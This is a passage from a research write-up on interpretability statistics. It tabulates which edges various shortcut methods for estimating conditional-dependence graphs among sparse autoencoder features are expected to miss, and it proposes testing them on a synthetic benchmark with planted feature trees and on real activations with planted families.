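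| Approximate blocks | Little harm if copies stay together | Loses it if the general feature is elsewhere | Loses edges between blocks | Loses edges and adds false ones | Cuts links between topics first |
| Keeping the k strongest correlations | Copies crowd out other candidates | Loses nearly all between rare features | Loses pairs with very different rates | Allows at most k edges under the AND rule | Loses links between topics first |
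| Nodewise lasso with the AND rule | Loses edges to other features | Finds it within families if λ is low | Can add false edges | Loses weaker edges | Loses edges too weak for λ |
| Thresholding and completion | Little harm | Loses nearly all between rare features | Loses pairs with very different rates | Adds indirect edges between neighbours | Loses most |
| Keeping edges that recur in most runs | Splits votes between copies | Loses it if runs are short | Loses rare specific features | Favours common neighbours | Loses most if runs are short |
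| Evidence of harm | Derived, and consistent with the pilot | Derived | Derived, with related failures on gene models | Derived, with simulations on other data | Derived |

None of the entries is a loss measured on SAE features. The abstract of *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* gives no figure for missed edges, and the pilot's author lists the relation to feature splitting and absorption as future work.

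Exact splitting is the safest shortcut. A correlation screen is the most worrying, because it removes whole classes of edges before the main estimation. Checking the discarded features after each regression would restore many exclusion edges within families, but not those between unrelated rare features, because the lasso itself removes them.

### A test with a planted graph

We could measure these losses by generating sparse activations from a known graph and running each shortcut on them. *SynthSAEBench* provides most of what we need. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features with preset firing rates, and 10,880 of these features belong to 128 trees. Each feature above the bottom level has four children, which fire only when their parent does and never at the same time as each other.

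The trees contain 10,752 parent–child pairs and 16,128 sibling pairs, for a total of 26,880 planted edges. They also contain 10,240 grandparent–grandchild pairs, which have correlated activations but should have no edge. A method that only reports strong correlations would wrongly report edges for many of these grandparent–grandchild pairs.

In this structure, each parent and its children form a fully connected group, and any two groups share at most one feature. So for on–off values, Loh and Wainwright's result implies that Θ is zero for every absent edge. The benchmark also adds weak correlations driven by 25 hidden factors, which would connect nearly every pair of features. We would have to turn these off at first, then restore them to test methods that handle hidden variables.

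The standard dataset would need some additions:

- near-copies of some features, with correlations from 0.9 to 0.99,
- a few hubs with hundreds of neighbours,
- features that fire as rarely as once per million samples, since the base rates stop at 1 in 2,000,
- weak links between features in different trees.

At this size, a server can also compute the full graphical lasso solution. Comparing each shortcut's result with this solution would isolate the error from the shortcut, and comparing the full solution with the planted graph would show the error from the penalty and the sample. We should score missed edges separately for each edge type, because a single accuracy figure could hide the loss of every exclusion edge. We should also sort false edges by whether they join indirectly related features or unrelated ones.

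The calculations above predict which edges a screen will lose. Suppose four siblings each cover a fifth of their parent's firings. Their partial correlations with one another are about −0.5, but a screen that drops pairs with marginal correlations smaller than 0.01 in absolute value will lose these edges if the parent fires on less than about 5 per cent of samples. It will keep the parent–child edges, whose marginal correlations are about 0.45. If a screen kept most of the sibling edges in practice, some part of this analysis would be wrong.

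The next step would be to train SAEs on the same artificial data and repeat the test on their features. Any further errors would come from the dictionary. The benchmark recommends SAEs with only 4,096 features, fewer than the true number of concepts, because real SAEs probably have too few as well. We could vary this width and the number of active features to see when the graph becomes inaccurate. One GPU can generate a billion samples in less than three hours.

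Artificial data leave out much of what makes real activations difficult, such as features that stay active over long passages. We could also plant edges in a real table of activations. For example, we could take an existing feature, assign each of its firings at random to one of five groups, and add an on–off column for four of the groups. The new columns would form a family with known edges to the original feature's on–off values and to one another, and no edges to anything else. We could also plant a duplicate by copying a feature and adding a little noise. We could then measure what each shortcut loses in a real dictionary without knowing the dictionary's true graph.
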